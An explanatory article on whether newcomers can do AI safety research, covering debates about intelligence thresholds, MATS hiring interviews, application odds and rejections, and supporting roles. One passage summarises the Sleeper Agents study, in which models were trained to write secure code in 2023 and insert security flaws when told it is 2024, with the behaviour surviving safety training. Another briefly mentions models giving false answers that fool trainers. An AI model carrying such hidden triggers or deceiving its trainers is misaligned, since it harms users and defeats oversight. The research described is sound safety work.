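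One critic called it "insane" to think that people are unlikely to make progress on alignment unless they discovered the problem for themselves. Nobody expects climate scientists to have discovered climate change on their own. The standard is also unfair to latecomers, because people who have already heard the arguments can't show that they would have thought of them alone. A better test, which newcomers can try today, is to find and fix the flaws in Yudkowsky's own essay. He was certain that some of his analysis was mistaken, and he wrote that correcting it takes the same ability as writing the list.

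But someone would have to judge the result, and Yudkowsky thought the field could not recognise real progress and that funders could not do so without his help. If that is true, outsiders have no independent way to check his claim that hardly anyone is doing good work. He may be right, but newcomers who accept the claim are mostly relying on his judgement.

*What alignment-relevant abilities might Terence Tao lack?* is a LessWrong question about the same passage. Tao is one of the most accomplished mathematicians alive. The questioner agreed that paying a young "supergenius" would probably not be enough, but wondered whether training could supply the missing abilities. They divided intelligence into IQ, roughly what intelligence tests measure, including working memory, speed and pattern recognition, and "consistency of world model", the ability to build a deep understanding over a long time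 and notice even tiny contradictions in it. They put Tao and John von Neumann near the human limit on IQ, and Einstein near the limit on consistency.

In this picture, IQ helps a person generate ideas, and consistency helps them judge which ideas are good. The questioner thought the field mainly lacked good judgement about ideas. They thought it might also need to generate ideas faster, because they guessed that another Einstein would be too slow to solve the problem in 20 years. In the best case they could imagine, a motivated and trustworthy 20-year-old Tao studies Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning, has Yudkowsky among his mentors, and works on the most important problems. They asked whether he would make far more progress than everyone has so far.

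The questioner suspected that people could learn techniques for noticing contradictions, and that those with very high IQs would benefit most. One respondent had long drawn a similar distinction between intelligence and wisdom. For them, wisdom included stepping back from a problem, learning from mistakes and watching for side effects. They thought someone could be "very wise and very dumb", and that wisdom might depend more on personality, culture or practice than on IQ.

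Nobody has tried the experiment with Tao or anyone like him, so the possibilities raised in the thread are untested. If the scarce ability is mostly a skill, newcomers can't rule themselves out before trying to learn it. If it is mostly innate and separate from IQ, exam results don't reveal much about who has it. So even if people who believe in a high threshold are right, a mediocre test score is weaker evidence of unsuitability than a discouraged person might think, though a high IQ would probably still help.

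### The case against looking for geniuses

A member of the AI safety community objected on the EA Forum to organisations, programme managers and coaches who look for "genius" researchers. People who use the word seldom explain what they are measuring. A very able person may seem ordinary in a single conversation because they are nervous or talk in an unfamiliar way, and the person judging them is probably not a genius. Judges are also likely to favour men and people from famous universities.

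The same writer argued that most discoveries build on many small advances. Niels Bohr and others made their breakthroughs with help from several lesser-known scientists, who each published one or two ideas about the structure of the atom, some of them wrong. One of these scientists was Anton van den Broek, a Dutch lawyer and amateur physicist who suggested in 1911 that an element's place in the periodic table matches the electric charge of its nucleus. The writer wanted organisations to look for persistence, honesty, curiosity, collaboration and openness to criticism as well as technical skill.

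A reader replied that the post would have been more convincing with examples of valuable AI safety research by people who were far from geniuses. Someone else pointed out that it would be awkward to describe a working researcher that way. The writer declined to give names, saying that any such judgement would be subjective and that she was arguing against making it. Her reluctance is understandable, but it leaves an important part of the argument without evidence. Employers who can't measure genius reliably will often choose the wrong people, but the research might still need genius.

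A LessWrong writer made a more heated case against telling people that they can't become good alignment researchers. The writer accepted that intelligence matters, and that a scientist with an IQ of 180 is more likely to win a Nobel Prize than one with an IQ of 140, but argued that IQ can't predict which of two equally intelligent mathematicians will become a number theorist, or what mistakes each will tend to make. Success might depend on a combination of eight qualities, in which case anyone who confidently dismisses a newcomer would need to know how that person scores on all eight.

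If a researcher's results depend on eight equally important qualities multiplied together, someone who is 20 per cent above average on all eight achieves about 4.3 times the average result (1.2⁸ ≈ 4.3). Someone who is 20 per cent above average on intelligence alone achieves 1.2 times the average. The numbers are invented, but a few researchers could achieve far more than the rest in this way even if there is no threshold they must pass, and intelligence would be only part of the reason.

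The writer also joked that if anyone could spot great alignment researchers at a glance, the training programmes should close and buy a Super Bowl advertisement instead. Alignment had no reproducible way of turning students into experts, as universities do, so the writer argued that it was a bad time to exclude people for not fitting a mould. At the end, the writer admitted that all this might be "just cope".

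Some readers disagreed. One asked for examples because they couldn't remember hearing anyone say such things. Another thought he could rank people he knew by IQ without much uncertainty, and offered to bet on it. He had decided against a fully technical career, partly because he thought he was less likely to excel at alignment research and partly because he had other strengths. This didn't trouble him, because what mattered was "having impact, not being an excellent alignment researcher".

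The commenter who assumed that a fifth of researchers create most of the value worried about how that belief affects people. Without further information, even people who will turn out to be in the top fifth must think they are four times as likely to be in the lower group. Those odds are correct for a newcomer who knows nothing else, but it would be a mistake to keep using them after getting better evidence, such as the results of a first project. The commenter thought interviewers made a similar mistake when they let one bad error persuade them that a candidate was near the bottom.

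### A newcomer who stopped feeling intimidated

In early 2024, a newcomer wrote on LessWrong that starting an alignment programme had convinced him that doing useful technical work was much more feasible than he had thought. He also wrote that there were more useful things to do than he had realised, and that he now saw that LessWrong's culture had intimidated him. He remembered someone saying that they had expected alignment to be about clever ideas, but "it's more like doing a bunch of kinda annoying things".

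His example was the "Sleeper Agents" paper, which Anthropic had just published. Its researchers trained language models to behave well in most circumstances but badly when given a trigger. One model wrote secure code when the year in its instructions was 2023, but inserted security flaws when it was 2024. The researchers then applied standard safety training and found that the hidden behaviour often survived, especially in the largest models.

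The newcomer thought this work was really good. It showed safety techniques failing to remove deceptive behaviour and gave other researchers a test case for new ones. But he saw no "200 IQ godly breakthrough idea" in it. The reasons for doing it were intuitive, the set-up was natural and the techniques were standard. He thought its value came from combining about a dozen fairly obvious ideas, designing and running the experiments carefully, and writing them up clearly.

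He was wary of hindsight, as he had not thought of the study himself, and certainly not from "the null string", Yudkowsky's phrase in *AGI Ruin* for working the problem out with no outside prompting. But he believed he could help the field produce more work like it, because at least some of the steps were not that hard. He had also heard plenty of good project ideas, and while an idea might take ten seconds or an hour to have, carrying it out properly might take ten hours or a year of full-time work. He therefore concluded that the field had a greater shortage of people to carry out projects than he had thought. He admitted that newcomers still struggle to come up with good projects, and that he had needed help with this himself.

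His account is useful because he compared what he had imagined with work he could examine. But a training programme had accepted him, so steps he found manageable might be too hard for many other people. A finished paper also doesn't show the choices behind it. Evan Hubinger, who led the Sleeper Agents study, had been thinking and writing about deceptive AI for years, which probably helped him see which of many plausible experiments was worth a year of a team's time. Most of the work may have required care and competence, while choosing the project required a rarer skill.

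### Different kinds of research

The newcomer was talking about experiments on existing AI systems. The Tao question was explicitly about "hard worlds", where alignment is so difficult that the easiest solution probably involves a new way of building AGI. Someone could be well suited to the experiments but have almost no chance of inventing the new approach, so both writers could be right about the work they had in mind.

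They would still disagree about which work reduces the danger. *AGI Ruin* harshly criticises researchers who choose problems on which they can appear to succeed and publish a paper. Someone who shares that view would not be reassured to learn that many people can do good experiments. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* is sceptical of attempts to solve alignment through elaborate mathematical proofs. Nearly all progress in deep learning, the method behind modern AI, has come from experiments, intuition and "dumb hacks", so the essay expects by default that progress in alignment will come in a similar way.

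Past progress in deep learning is good evidence about how people make AI more capable, but it is weaker evidence about alignment if the reader who argued for a threshold is right that alignment has much worse feedback. The Sleeper Agents study shows that researchers can learn something by testing safety techniques on today's models. Nobody yet knows how much of what they learn will still hold for systems far more capable than people. If more of it holds, the field depends less on a few exceptional theorists.

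Another commenter rejected the idea that one person could solve alignment as Einstein developed general relativity. They argued that judging a serious proposal would require cognitive science, law, economics, control theory, computer science and more, so no single researcher or small group could do it. Someone replied that it is unwise to rule out approaches when nobody knows how to find a solution. If the first commenter is right, the field needs people who can work across disciplines, and a team may not need any exceptionally intelligent members.

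One participant in a discussion of talent needs compared AI safety to a period in physics when, in Paul Dirac's words, "second-rate physicists could do first-rate work". The comparison is encouraging, but those physicists were working just after a great theoretical breakthrough. People who think AI safety research requires exceptional intelligence would answer that alignment hasn't had such a breakthrough yet.

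### What employers and training programmes look for

MATS, a programme that pairs aspiring AI safety researchers with experienced mentors, interviewed 31 research leaders, funders and other experts about what employers need. The resulting paper, *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (yams, Jones and colleagues, 2024), sorts the people employers want into three types.

Connectors link theory with experiments and develop new lines of research. Examples include Hubinger and Paul Christiano, who has proposed several influential approaches to alignment. Iterators run experiments quickly and learn from each result. The main example is Ethan Perez, who also co-wrote the Sleeper Agents paper. Amplifiers understand the research well enough to contribute, but are best at managing people and projects or explaining the work.

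The debate about thresholds is mostly about connectors, and in 2024 few organisations wanted to hire one. Small organisations often existed to pursue their founders' ideas and had little use for someone with a different vision. One interviewee said that a newcomer's ideas would have to be really good, because there were already many "idea guys" whose ideas weren't very good. Safety teams at large AI companies had a backlog of experiments and were most eager to hire experienced iterators. Many applicants to training programmes hoped to become connectors, so some may have been judging themselves by the standards of a role that few organisations were trying to fill.

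Yams and colleagues reported that most interviewees thought the reliable way to identify a promising connector was for several experts to talk with the person at length, usually over weeks. Only a few thought that measures of general intelligence were enough, or that a timed programming test would predict other kinds of reasoning about AI safety. Iterators were easier to identify from their papers, code and test results. If two people had the same score on a programming test, Yams and colleagues would prefer the one who finished sooner.

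Employers therefore care about ability, even if few ask for an IQ score. Speed on a programming test probably reflects both practice and general intelligence. Large AI companies also required very strong software skills, because a weaker programmer can get lost in their enormous codebases. Since the interviewees mostly met candidates who were already highly selected, they may have noticed differences in intelligence less than differences in experience or judgement.

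MATS also relied on selection because its research phase lasts only ten weeks. Its staff found it more reliable to choose people who were "90 percent of the way there" than to train even a fast learner from scratch. People may still be able to learn the other 90 percent. Yams and colleagues thought it usually takes years to develop the skills for a meaningful contribution, but that someone with proven technical ability could become a useful iterator relatively quickly, given a problem and a supportive community. Ryan Kidd of MATS later told the podcast Into AI Safety that finding more amplifiers was the field's low-hanging fruit.

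In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS. Many talented junior researchers were entering the field, but there were too few senior people to supervise them. Organisations had become extremely selective, preferring people who could set their own direction and contribute straight away. Ten senior researchers who can each supervise three juniors would have to turn away 270 of 300 applicants, even if all 300 could do useful work. A very high hiring bar can therefore come from a shortage of supervisors, and it is weak evidence of the minimum ability that the research requires.

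Teichman's interviewees relied most on having worked with a candidate, or on a recommendation from a colleague whose standards they knew. Ordinary academic references were of little use because, as one interviewee put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant". Perhaps the most essential skill, and the hardest to teach, was research taste, which means finding promising questions, choosing projects of a sensible size and setting priorities without constant guidance. Even a three-month project was often too short to tell whether someone could work this independently or did well only under close supervision.

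For governance jobs, by contrast, employers said that many technically strong candidates didn't know which government agencies existed or how officials make policy. These candidates needed experience inside institutions. They also needed to be able to explain technical matters to non-experts, build relationships with opponents and accept partial victories. Interviewees thought these social skills separated successful candidates from strong analysts who struggled. Teichman spoke to fewer people in governance, so this part of his account is less certain.

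These interviews show what employers believe they need, which may differ from what makes research succeed. MATS also benefits if people believe that its kind of training and mentors' references matter. But it reported the minority who trusted intelligence tests, and its account fits the evidence that people in the field overestimate how much their peers value intelligence.

### What AI research agents are changing

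AI agents can now do some of the experimental work that reassured the newcomer in 2024. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated how often its agents finished research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, so better models may not explain the whole increase.

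*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). These figures come from one company's research on AI in general, so the rates for safety research may differ.

Teichman's interviewees expected automation to raise the standard expected of people. Senior engineers could recognise and correct badly designed AI code, while junior engineers often accepted it and built something that others had to rewrite. Within two to five years, organisations expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution and more people with research taste, strategic judgement and the ability to direct AI systems. Most of the technical organisations thought connectors would become more valuable within two years, although few had wanted them in 2024.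 When a reader asked how far to trust such predictions, someone from MATS replied that the team had not formally assessed how accurate its 2024 report had proved. Judging by the past, they expected the new predictions to be "directionally correct, but subject to change", and suggested checking in two years.

OpenAI's researchers still criticised the agents' judgement. They sampled ideas from the development of GPT-6 Astra and credited those ideas to people. But they said Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that they would keep having better ideas than the agents.

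## How can a newcomer test whether they are suited to research?

People judge their own ability least accurately when the question is general and the work is unfamiliar. Someone who wonders whether they could do AI safety research will usually learn more by trying a small piece of it than by thinking about how smart they are.

### The case for trying before deciding

One EA Forum writer argued that it is hard to know whether you could be very good at something until you try it, and that some careers do far more good than others. The writer therefore advised people to start with the career in which they would do the most good if they turned out to be very good at it, and to rule it out only for a sound reason. The writer ranked technical AI safety research first and wanted a large share of early-career people in EA to try it for a few months, or until first-hand experience showed that it didn't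 suit them.

Suppose a woman has a 5 per cent chance of being very good at research, in which case she would do ten times as much good as in her next-best career. If a test would reliably show whether she is, taking it would raise the good she can expect to do by 0.05 × 9, or 45 per cent. A three-month test takes about 0.6 per cent of a forty-year career, so it is well worth taking. But if she would do only 10 per cent more good in research, the expected gain falls to 0.5 per cent and the test isn't worth taking. These numbers are invented, but they show that the argument depends heavily on how much careers differ in the good they do.

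In May 2023 the writer withdrew the conclusion because AI governance had come to seem more tractable and alignment research less so. They now thought most people early in their careers should try governance, unless they had exceptional research talent or a very strong fit for something else. They still stood by their reasoning about the order in which to test careers, which works equally well with governance first.

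The writer also thought people ruled themselves out too easily. Some said that too many people "way smarter than me" were already doing the research, but those people sometimes just knew concepts and vocabulary that a newcomer might learn in a couple of weeks. Better reasons for skipping the test included having a job they would lose a lot by leaving, or scoring below 700 in SAT mathematics after studying reasonably hard. The writer gave no evidence for that cut-off.

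### What a test costs

Pivotal, which runs an AI safety research fellowship, estimates that it accepts about 3.5 per cent of applicants. Pivotal's *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* offers a calculator for deciding whether to apply. The calculator takes what the person would gain from the fellowship, subtracts what they would otherwise have earned, and multiplies the result by their chance of getting in. It then adds a little for what they learn by applying and subtracts the value of their time.

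One of its examples is a student who gives herself a 2 per cent chance. She values the stipend and expenses at £7,500, and the mentoring, contacts and good she might do at £8,000. Otherwise she would earn £3,000. Her expected gain is 0.02 × (£7,500 + £8,000 − £3,000) = £250. Adding £10 for information and subtracting £80 for four hours' work leaves her £180 ahead. A professional has a 10 per cent chance, but he would give up £16,000 in pay for the same £7,500 and other benefits he values at £10,000, so his expected gain is only £150. Adding £10 for information and subtracting £180 for three hours of his time leaves him £20 behind.

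A discouraged reader replied that the calculator made applying look too attractive. Many applicants are looking for work, so an hour spent on one application leaves less time for others. A few exceptional people may have very good odds while most have almost none. Most programmes send no feedback, and a string of rejections is demoralising. Pivotal answered that people who hate applying can set a higher value on their time. That accounts for the unpleasantness of applying, but not for the risk that a rejection makes someone stop applying altogether.

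The calculator also treats every pound as equal, though a lower stipend might leave one person with slightly less savings that year and another unable to pay the rent. People with dependants, debts or no savings can least afford to leave a job for a test, so they have more reason to start with something free that they can do in the evenings. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research* suggests that for many people the best test is an ordinary job as a machine-learning engineer, which pays a salary.

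### Tests from six hours to several months

In an appendix to the EA Forum post, a contributor who called his own opinion "highly non-expert" suggests spending at least six hours on the open problem of eliciting latent knowledge. This means getting an AI to report what it knows even when a false answer would look just as good to its trainers. If these are some of the worst six hours of the newcomer's week, research may not be for them.

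A LessWrong moderator proposed a test of about 20 hours for newcomers who want to post about AI. They spend about 16 hours reading background material and about four thinking seriously about the topic. They look for one sub-question they can't answer, make some progress on it, and post the result. The moderator thinks original research takes a significant combination of intelligence and dedication, and doesn't promise that everyone who completes the test will be a good fit. But a moderator can then judge from the work whether doing more is likely to be a good use of the person's time.

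Unlike reading alone, this test gives other people something to criticise. A good result is more informative than a bad one, since few people do their best thinking in their first four hours on a subject. The test also requires conceptual reasoning and clear writing, so someone who might be excellent at running experiments could do badly.

For experimental work, 80,000 Hours reports a rough standard from Google DeepMind's safety team, which was probably interested in interviewing engineers who could "reproduce a typical ML paper in a few hundred hours". A hiring manager at Anthropic wanted to interview anyone who could add a complex feature to a major machine-learning library, or fix a very serious bug in one, with a few weeks' work. Both standards are several years old, and AI agents can now write much of the code. A newcomer who replicates a paper with an agent's help should therefore check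 that they can find the agent's mistakes and explain why they got those results.

A few hundred hours is too long for many people to work alone. SPAR, a part-time online programme, matches newcomers with mentors for projects that typically take 5 to 20 hours a week. The work is unpaid. SPAR doesn't require research experience, and many of its successful participants had none.

Full-time fellowships pay, but are harder to get into. The University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program* describes four months of research with a mentor and a stipend of $3,850 a week. Applicants need strong Python skills but not a doctorate, published papers or machine learning experience, according to USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026). The people who get in may have much more experience than the application requires.

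### What two people learned by trying

*Reflections on my first year of AI safety research* is by a software engineer who entered the field with three or four years' experience and almost no machine learning. They got into MATS, then called SERI MATS, but felt they achieved little during the program. Their goal had been to get in, and they had no particular research in mind. They also spent a lot of time trying to get better at mathematics, where they would never match people who had competed in international olympiads.

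The engineer next tried mechanistic interpretability, which means studying a neural network's internal parts to work out how it produces its answers. In a two-week trial project, a younger and "quite brilliant" partner did most of the work. When the two stopped working together after a week, the engineer had no idea how to continue and gave up within days. The partner got a place on the programme. The engineer later called the split the best thing that could have happened, because getting in on the strength of the partner's work would probably have led to two unproductive and miserable months there.

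By then they had already accepted six months' funding for another interpretability project. On that project they put off asking their collaborator, Joseph Bloom, for information they needed, because they assumed a more intelligent person wouldn't need it. They later decided this was silly because it helped nobody. The delay also made the test less accurate, because some of what looked like low ability was a lack of information.

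When a reader asked in the comments for evidence that the engineer was unsuited to this work, the engineer replied that it felt like drudgery, that they rarely knew what to do after the first one or two obvious steps, and that they struggled to connect daily tasks with the larger goal. They had none of these problems when they worked on evaluations, which test what AI systems can do and how they behave. The UK government's AI task force then hired them for that kind of work. If a general lack of intelligence were the problem, it should have shown up in evaluations too.

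The other newcomer was a 36-year-old iPhone app developer who had lost their job but had severance pay and savings. They took ARBOx, a three-week course that ended with two weeks in Oxford, and were often the weaker partner in pair programming. Their partners had postgraduate or professional experience of machine learning, while the developer was still trying to remember basic commands. The developer found this useful because patient partners could show them what they didn't understand, and afterwards worked through the basics of ARENA, a well-known AI safety engineering course, at their own pace.

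They learned most about their fit by applying to SPAR. While filling in the form, they noticed that they couldn't get excited about reading and writing papers or seeking grants, and that they would rather build tools for researchers. They had worried about being the slowest person in the room, but after two months and one application, they instead had a preference between two kinds of job. An AI model edited the published account, which may partly explain why its lessons are so neat.

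### How little one rejection shows

MATS accepted 33 per cent of applicants in summer 2022, when it first held open applications, and 4.3 per cent in summer 2025. For summer 2026, MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* counts 2,203 applicants, of whom 804 reached the stage where mentors chose between them. Mentors ranked 189 people, but only 126 (5.7 per cent of applicants) got offers. The other 63, a third of those ranked, went on a waiting list.

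Suppose, hypothetically, that programmes like this accept 15 per cent of suitable applicants and 2 per cent of unsuitable ones, and that an applicant starts with a 50 per cent chance of being suitable. One rejection lowers that chance to 0.85 ÷ (0.85 + 0.98), or about 46 per cent. Ten independent rejections lower it to 0.85¹⁰ ÷ (0.85¹⁰ + 0.98¹⁰), or about 19 per cent. A single acceptance, starting from 50 per cent, would raise it to 0.15 ÷ (0.15 + 0.02), or about 88 per cent. Acceptance is much stronger evidence than rejection because the programmes rarely accept unsuitable applicants but reject most applicants of both kinds.

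How far he got also matters. Suppose 40 per cent of suitable applicants and 10 per cent of unsuitable ones reach the final round, and the acceptance rates stay the same. Then 25 per cent of suitable applicants and 8 per cent of unsuitable ones are rejected in that round. If he is one of them, his chance of being suitable rises to about 76 per cent (25 ÷ 33), despite the rejection. If he was rejected earlier, it drops to 40 per cent (60 ÷ 150).

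*Recovering from Rejection* is by someone who took two such results as signs that he was unsuited to the work, when they suggested the opposite. He reached the last step of GiveWell's hiring process, didn't get the job, and decided he wasn't qualified to work in effective altruism. He then spent 18 months as a freelance tutor and writer, feeling dissatisfied. In 2018 he reached the last step at Open Philanthropy, was rejected again, and planned to look for a coding bootcamp. Throughout this time, he never searched online for "effective altruism jobs".

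He happened to fill in a short 80,000 Hours survey, which led to an invitation from Open Philanthropy to apply for an operations job, and then to a workshop where he heard about many more openings. He applied for seven or eight jobs over the next six months, and one application led to a job at the Centre for Effective Altruism. He later listed focusing on the result "no job" instead of "final round interview" as one of his mistakes. Like Melchin, he had applied for too few jobs to learn much from the results. He credits luck for his recovery, and others in his position may never have seen the survey.

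### Why ten rejections may not count as ten

The 19 per cent figure assumes that each programme judges the applicant independently, but people reuse their CVs, referees and essays. Astra, another fellowship, accepts the coding score and references from a MATS application, so one lukewarm reference could lead to rejection from both. If a single fault caused all ten rejections, they are little more evidence than one rejection, and the man's chance of being suitable is closer to 46 per cent.

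Figures in SPAR's *Advice for applying* fit this. In autumn 2025, 13 per cent of people who applied to one or two projects got a place, compared with 33 per cent of those who applied to six to ten. If every application had the same independent chance, someone who applied to eight projects would get in about half the time. People who applied to more projects may also have spent less time on each application, or applied to projects that suited them less.

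Selection is also noisy. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compares information from applications with the ratings mentors later gave successful applicants. This information explained 8, 34 and 26 per cent of the variation in ratings in three cohorts. MATS (2026) also found that coding test scores helped predict who got a place but not how highly mentors rated them. The comparisons with mentor ratings exclude rejected applicants, so they may understate how well applications identify clearly unsuitable people.

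Mentors also look for different skills. According to MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, mentors working on interpretability gave much weight to mathematics and research skills, while those working on the control and oversight of AI systems cared more about software engineering and soft skills. Fourteen people who failed the central screening were already training with Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher. Mentors still ranked 57 per cent of them, mostly through Nanda's own selection process. He had probably seen more of their ability than an application form could show.

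Two applicants' accounts show how inconsistent application results can be. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025) is by someone who was rejected by MATS despite full marks in its coding test, but received offers from Astra and the ERA fellowship. SPAR initially rejected them too, which surprised two mentors who had interviewed them. There had apparently been a misunderstanding about how selection worked, and SPAR gave them a place after they talked to the organisers. In *My MATS 11.0 application experience*, an applicant describes scoring 435 out of 600 in a different coding test, which seemed to be near the bottom of the range. Astra and OpenAI's safety fellowship had already rejected them, and so did eight of the nine mentor groups they applied to, but the ninth accepted them. People who receive only rejections are less likely to publish their experiences,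 so these accounts can't show how often persistence leads to an offer.

MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* has better evidence. Mentors ranked 15.2 per cent of returning applicants and 6.2 per cent of first-time applicants. Some of the returning applicants had probably improved, but others may have reapplied because they had nearly got in before, while weaker candidates gave up. Someone rejected at the first stage therefore can't expect their own chances to more than double.

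### Getting more from a rejection

Detailed feedback is more useful than a plain rejection because strong and weak applicants receive different comments. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* reviews letters from more than 20 organisations and finds that almost all invite people to apply again, which tells an applicant very little when everyone gets the same letter. A few programmes do distinguish between applicants. ML4Good, which runs introductory courses, has seven versions of its letter, including ones for people who nearly got in, people who are overqualified and people who applied for the wrong kind of work. MATS sent long comments on a test project to one applicant who had reached its third stage, though a language model wrote many of them.

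Applicants who get no specific feedback can ask someone in the field to read the same work. The reader might say that the experiment lacked a proper comparison, which the applicant could fix in two weeks, or that the idea was sound but the write-up didn't explain it clearly. In *Lateral workshop applications*, the organisers of one selective event admit that they surely rejected a handful of people because they misread how those people described their backgrounds. Clearer writing might have changed those decisions.

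### When it is reasonable to stop

The software engineer who left interpretability thinks it is worth having a point at which one is willing to give up, though probably not the first failure. *Recovering from Rejection* likewise says there may be a number of rejections after which people should stop, or at least discuss their approach with someone, but that it is "a lot higher than two". Choosing the point in advance is easier, because later each near miss will look like a reason to continue. Someone with six months' savings might decide to spend three months on a project and eight applications, then return to paid work unless a researcher who had read the project encouraged them to go on.

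Some results justify stopping sooner. If several people who have read the work make the same serious criticism independently, and months of practice with good help haven't fixed it, the problem is unlikely to be bad luck. The same is true if applications keep failing at the first stage after the person has gained experience and rewritten them. Lasting boredom is also a reason to stop, but 80,000 Hours warns that enjoyment can follow expertise, so boredom that lasts six months is much better evidence than a few dull hours. The case for stopping is stronger if another kind of work comes easily, as evaluations did for the engineer. Anyone whose savings, health or family are suffering can stop without first deciding whether they have the ability.

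The reader who questioned the engineer suggested a useful question for making the decision. At what odds would the engineer bet that they still wouldn't be competitive in interpretability after two more years of serious effort? The engineer thought they might eventually do reasonably well, but that other people would get there faster and make better use of an organisation's money. That was enough reason to leave, even if they believed they could do the work.

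Two years is also a long time in this field. *80,000 Hours' Benjamin Todd on why we're updating our career advice* reports that some leading AI researchers see a 60 per cent chance that AI will begin automating AI research by the end of 2028. Someone who started two years of retraining in December 2026 would finish around then. They would take less risk by learning skills that other employers also want and by showing their work to researchers every few weeks instead of waiting until they feel ready.

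## What can people contribute outside leading research roles?

Someone who gives up on becoming a researcher may still be able to help researchers get more done, even if the researchers are better at every part of the job. This is because of comparative advantage, an idea the economist David Ricardo made famous in 1817 to explain why countries gain from trade. Scott Alexander has used it to console people who feel they lack talent.

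### How a slower worker can raise the total

Amira and Joe each work 160 hours a month for an AI safety group that must send its funders four reports a month. Amira needs 40 hours to run an experiment and 20 to write a report. Joe needs 160 hours for an experiment and 32 for a report, so he is slower at both.

Amira alone would spend 80 hours on the four reports and have time for two experiments. If Joe joined and did research, he would add one experiment, making three. If he wrote all four reports instead, in 128 hours, Amira could run four experiments. In the time it takes each of them to write a report, Amira could do half an experiment but Joe could do only a fifth of one, so his comparative advantage is in reports, even though she writes them faster.

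The most useful task for someone isn't always the one they do best. Ben West makes this point in the title of a post on the reading list in Lizka's *Intro to career choice* (2022). For example, a good programmer who is only fair at bookkeeping may contribute most to a group by keeping its accounts, if everyone else there can program and nobody else can do the bookkeeping.

The example also assumes that Joe already has the job. If the group can afford one more person and another applicant would write the reports just as well, hiring Joe adds nothing. Managing Joe also takes up Amira's time. If she spends 40 hours a month instructing him and checking his work, the group gets three experiments, but if she spends 80, it gets only two, which she could have managed alone. Some jobs also have a minimum standard, since the group might lose its grant over one bad report. And the theory doesn't imply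 that Joe can earn a living this way. Two extra experiments a month may be worth a lot to the world, but a funder might still prefer to spend the money for Joe's salary on something else.

### Ryan Carey's route into research

Ryan Carey finished a medical degree in Australia in 2012, according to *Ryan Carey CV*. In *SHOW*, an EA Forum post about careers, Carey and Tegan McCaslin (2019) write that he then interned for 80,000 Hours, where he thought his work was "far from extraordinary", and that someone told him he would probably be more useful as a funder than as a researcher.

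Carey still thought research offered his best chance of doing a lot of good, but he needed better mathematics and programming, so he took a master's degree in bioinformatics. When he graduated in 2015, he didn't have enough experience to lead a project, so he asked MIRI whether it could use a research assistant. He spent a year there working under Jessica Taylor, who was also young and had no better credentials than he did. He improved much faster at MIRI than he had in a machine-learning laboratory, and much faster in the laboratory than from classes or studying alone. In November 2018 he became a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and he led its AI safety team from 2019.

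Whoever advised Carey to be a funder may have judged his skills correctly at the time, but he spent the next four years acquiring different ones. He wasn't a typical beginner, since he had a medical degree with distinction and could ask well-informed people in the movement which skills were scarce. We also can't tell from one success how often the same plan fails, and Carey warned that his path had included false starts and rejections.

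Carey now has a supporting role as a research manager, according to MATS's *Ryan Carey*. This sort of job suits the people MATS calls amplifiers. When an Italian medical student asked about making a similar move, in *From medicine to AI interpretability*, Carey said it was possible, but that skill at problem-solving and coding makes a far bigger difference in AI than in medicine. He suggested that the student consider whether programming came easily. He added that the most useful and interesting roles within reach were often close to research, such as research manager or policy adviser.

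### Four options after several rejections

SHOW stands for "get skilled, get humble, get outside, get weird". Carey and McCaslin wrote it for people who had spent a year applying for jobs without success and suspected that their skills weren't yet competitive.

Getting skilled means using a degree or an ordinary job to learn something effective altruism needs. They thought this was probably the safest option for most people, because supervision makes learning easier and is much more available outside the movement. They leaned towards specialised skills because specialists compete with fewer people, whereas a "talented EA generalist" has to be extraordinary to stand out. The main risk is spending years on training that sounds relevant but isn't.

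Getting humble means assisting someone more senior, as Carey did at MIRI. If a few researchers produce most of the value in a field, saving one of them an hour is worth a great deal. Many people are discouraged by the belief that only the top 1 per cent matter, but that belief is also a reason to become an assistant.

Carey and McCaslin estimated that the number of people asking MIRI or the Future of Humanity Institute for work as research assistants was "something like thirty times lower" than the number applying to be researchers. One of them told a commenter that this was an order-of-magnitude guess based on experience at various organisations. The commenter, who worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism, had seen something similar. In 2018 they had been one of several hundred applicants for a research job at Open Philanthropy, but one of very few for several operations and executive-assistant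 jobs elsewhere, and perhaps the only applicant for one of them.

Another commenter objected that this compared advertised research jobs with assistant jobs that people had to ask for. The author guessed that advertised researcher jobs attracted only 3 to 10 times as many applicants as advertised assistant jobs. If 300 people apply to be a researcher, that means 30 to 100 apply to be an assistant, compared with 10 at the original ratio. An assistant job may therefore be easier to get, but it is far from guaranteed.

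The author also thought that about half of researchers could use an assistant, whether or not they were hiring. Many didn't advertise because they doubted they would find anyone worth the paperwork. But the strong candidates who wrote to them had often met them at a conference or come with a referral, so this demand is little help to someone without contacts. A researcher may also lack the time to manage an assistant or the money to pay one.

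Getting outside means working in fields that few effective altruists enter. Carey and McCaslin's example was Jason Matheny, who became director of IARPA, a research agency for the American intelligence services. They thought most people in EA avoided security and defence partly because the culture didn't appeal to them. This option gives people more employers to choose from, but a job like Matheny's still requires someone very able.

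Getting weird means finding a project that fewer than ten people in the world are working on. AI safety was once like that, and some of its early researchers now run organisations. Carey and McCaslin thought this option was the riskiest and suited the fewest people, because a neglected idea picked at random is almost certainly worthless. They also warned of the unilateralist's curse, where nine out of ten people sensibly decide against a harmful project, but the one who most overrates it may go ahead alone. A person who already distrusts their own judgement should at least show the idea to several others first.

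Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours suggested that people who think they are more capable than employers can tell should demonstrate it in a way that takes very little of a senior person's time, such as through a visible project. He thought many prominent people in EA had been writers partly because anyone can read and judge an essay.

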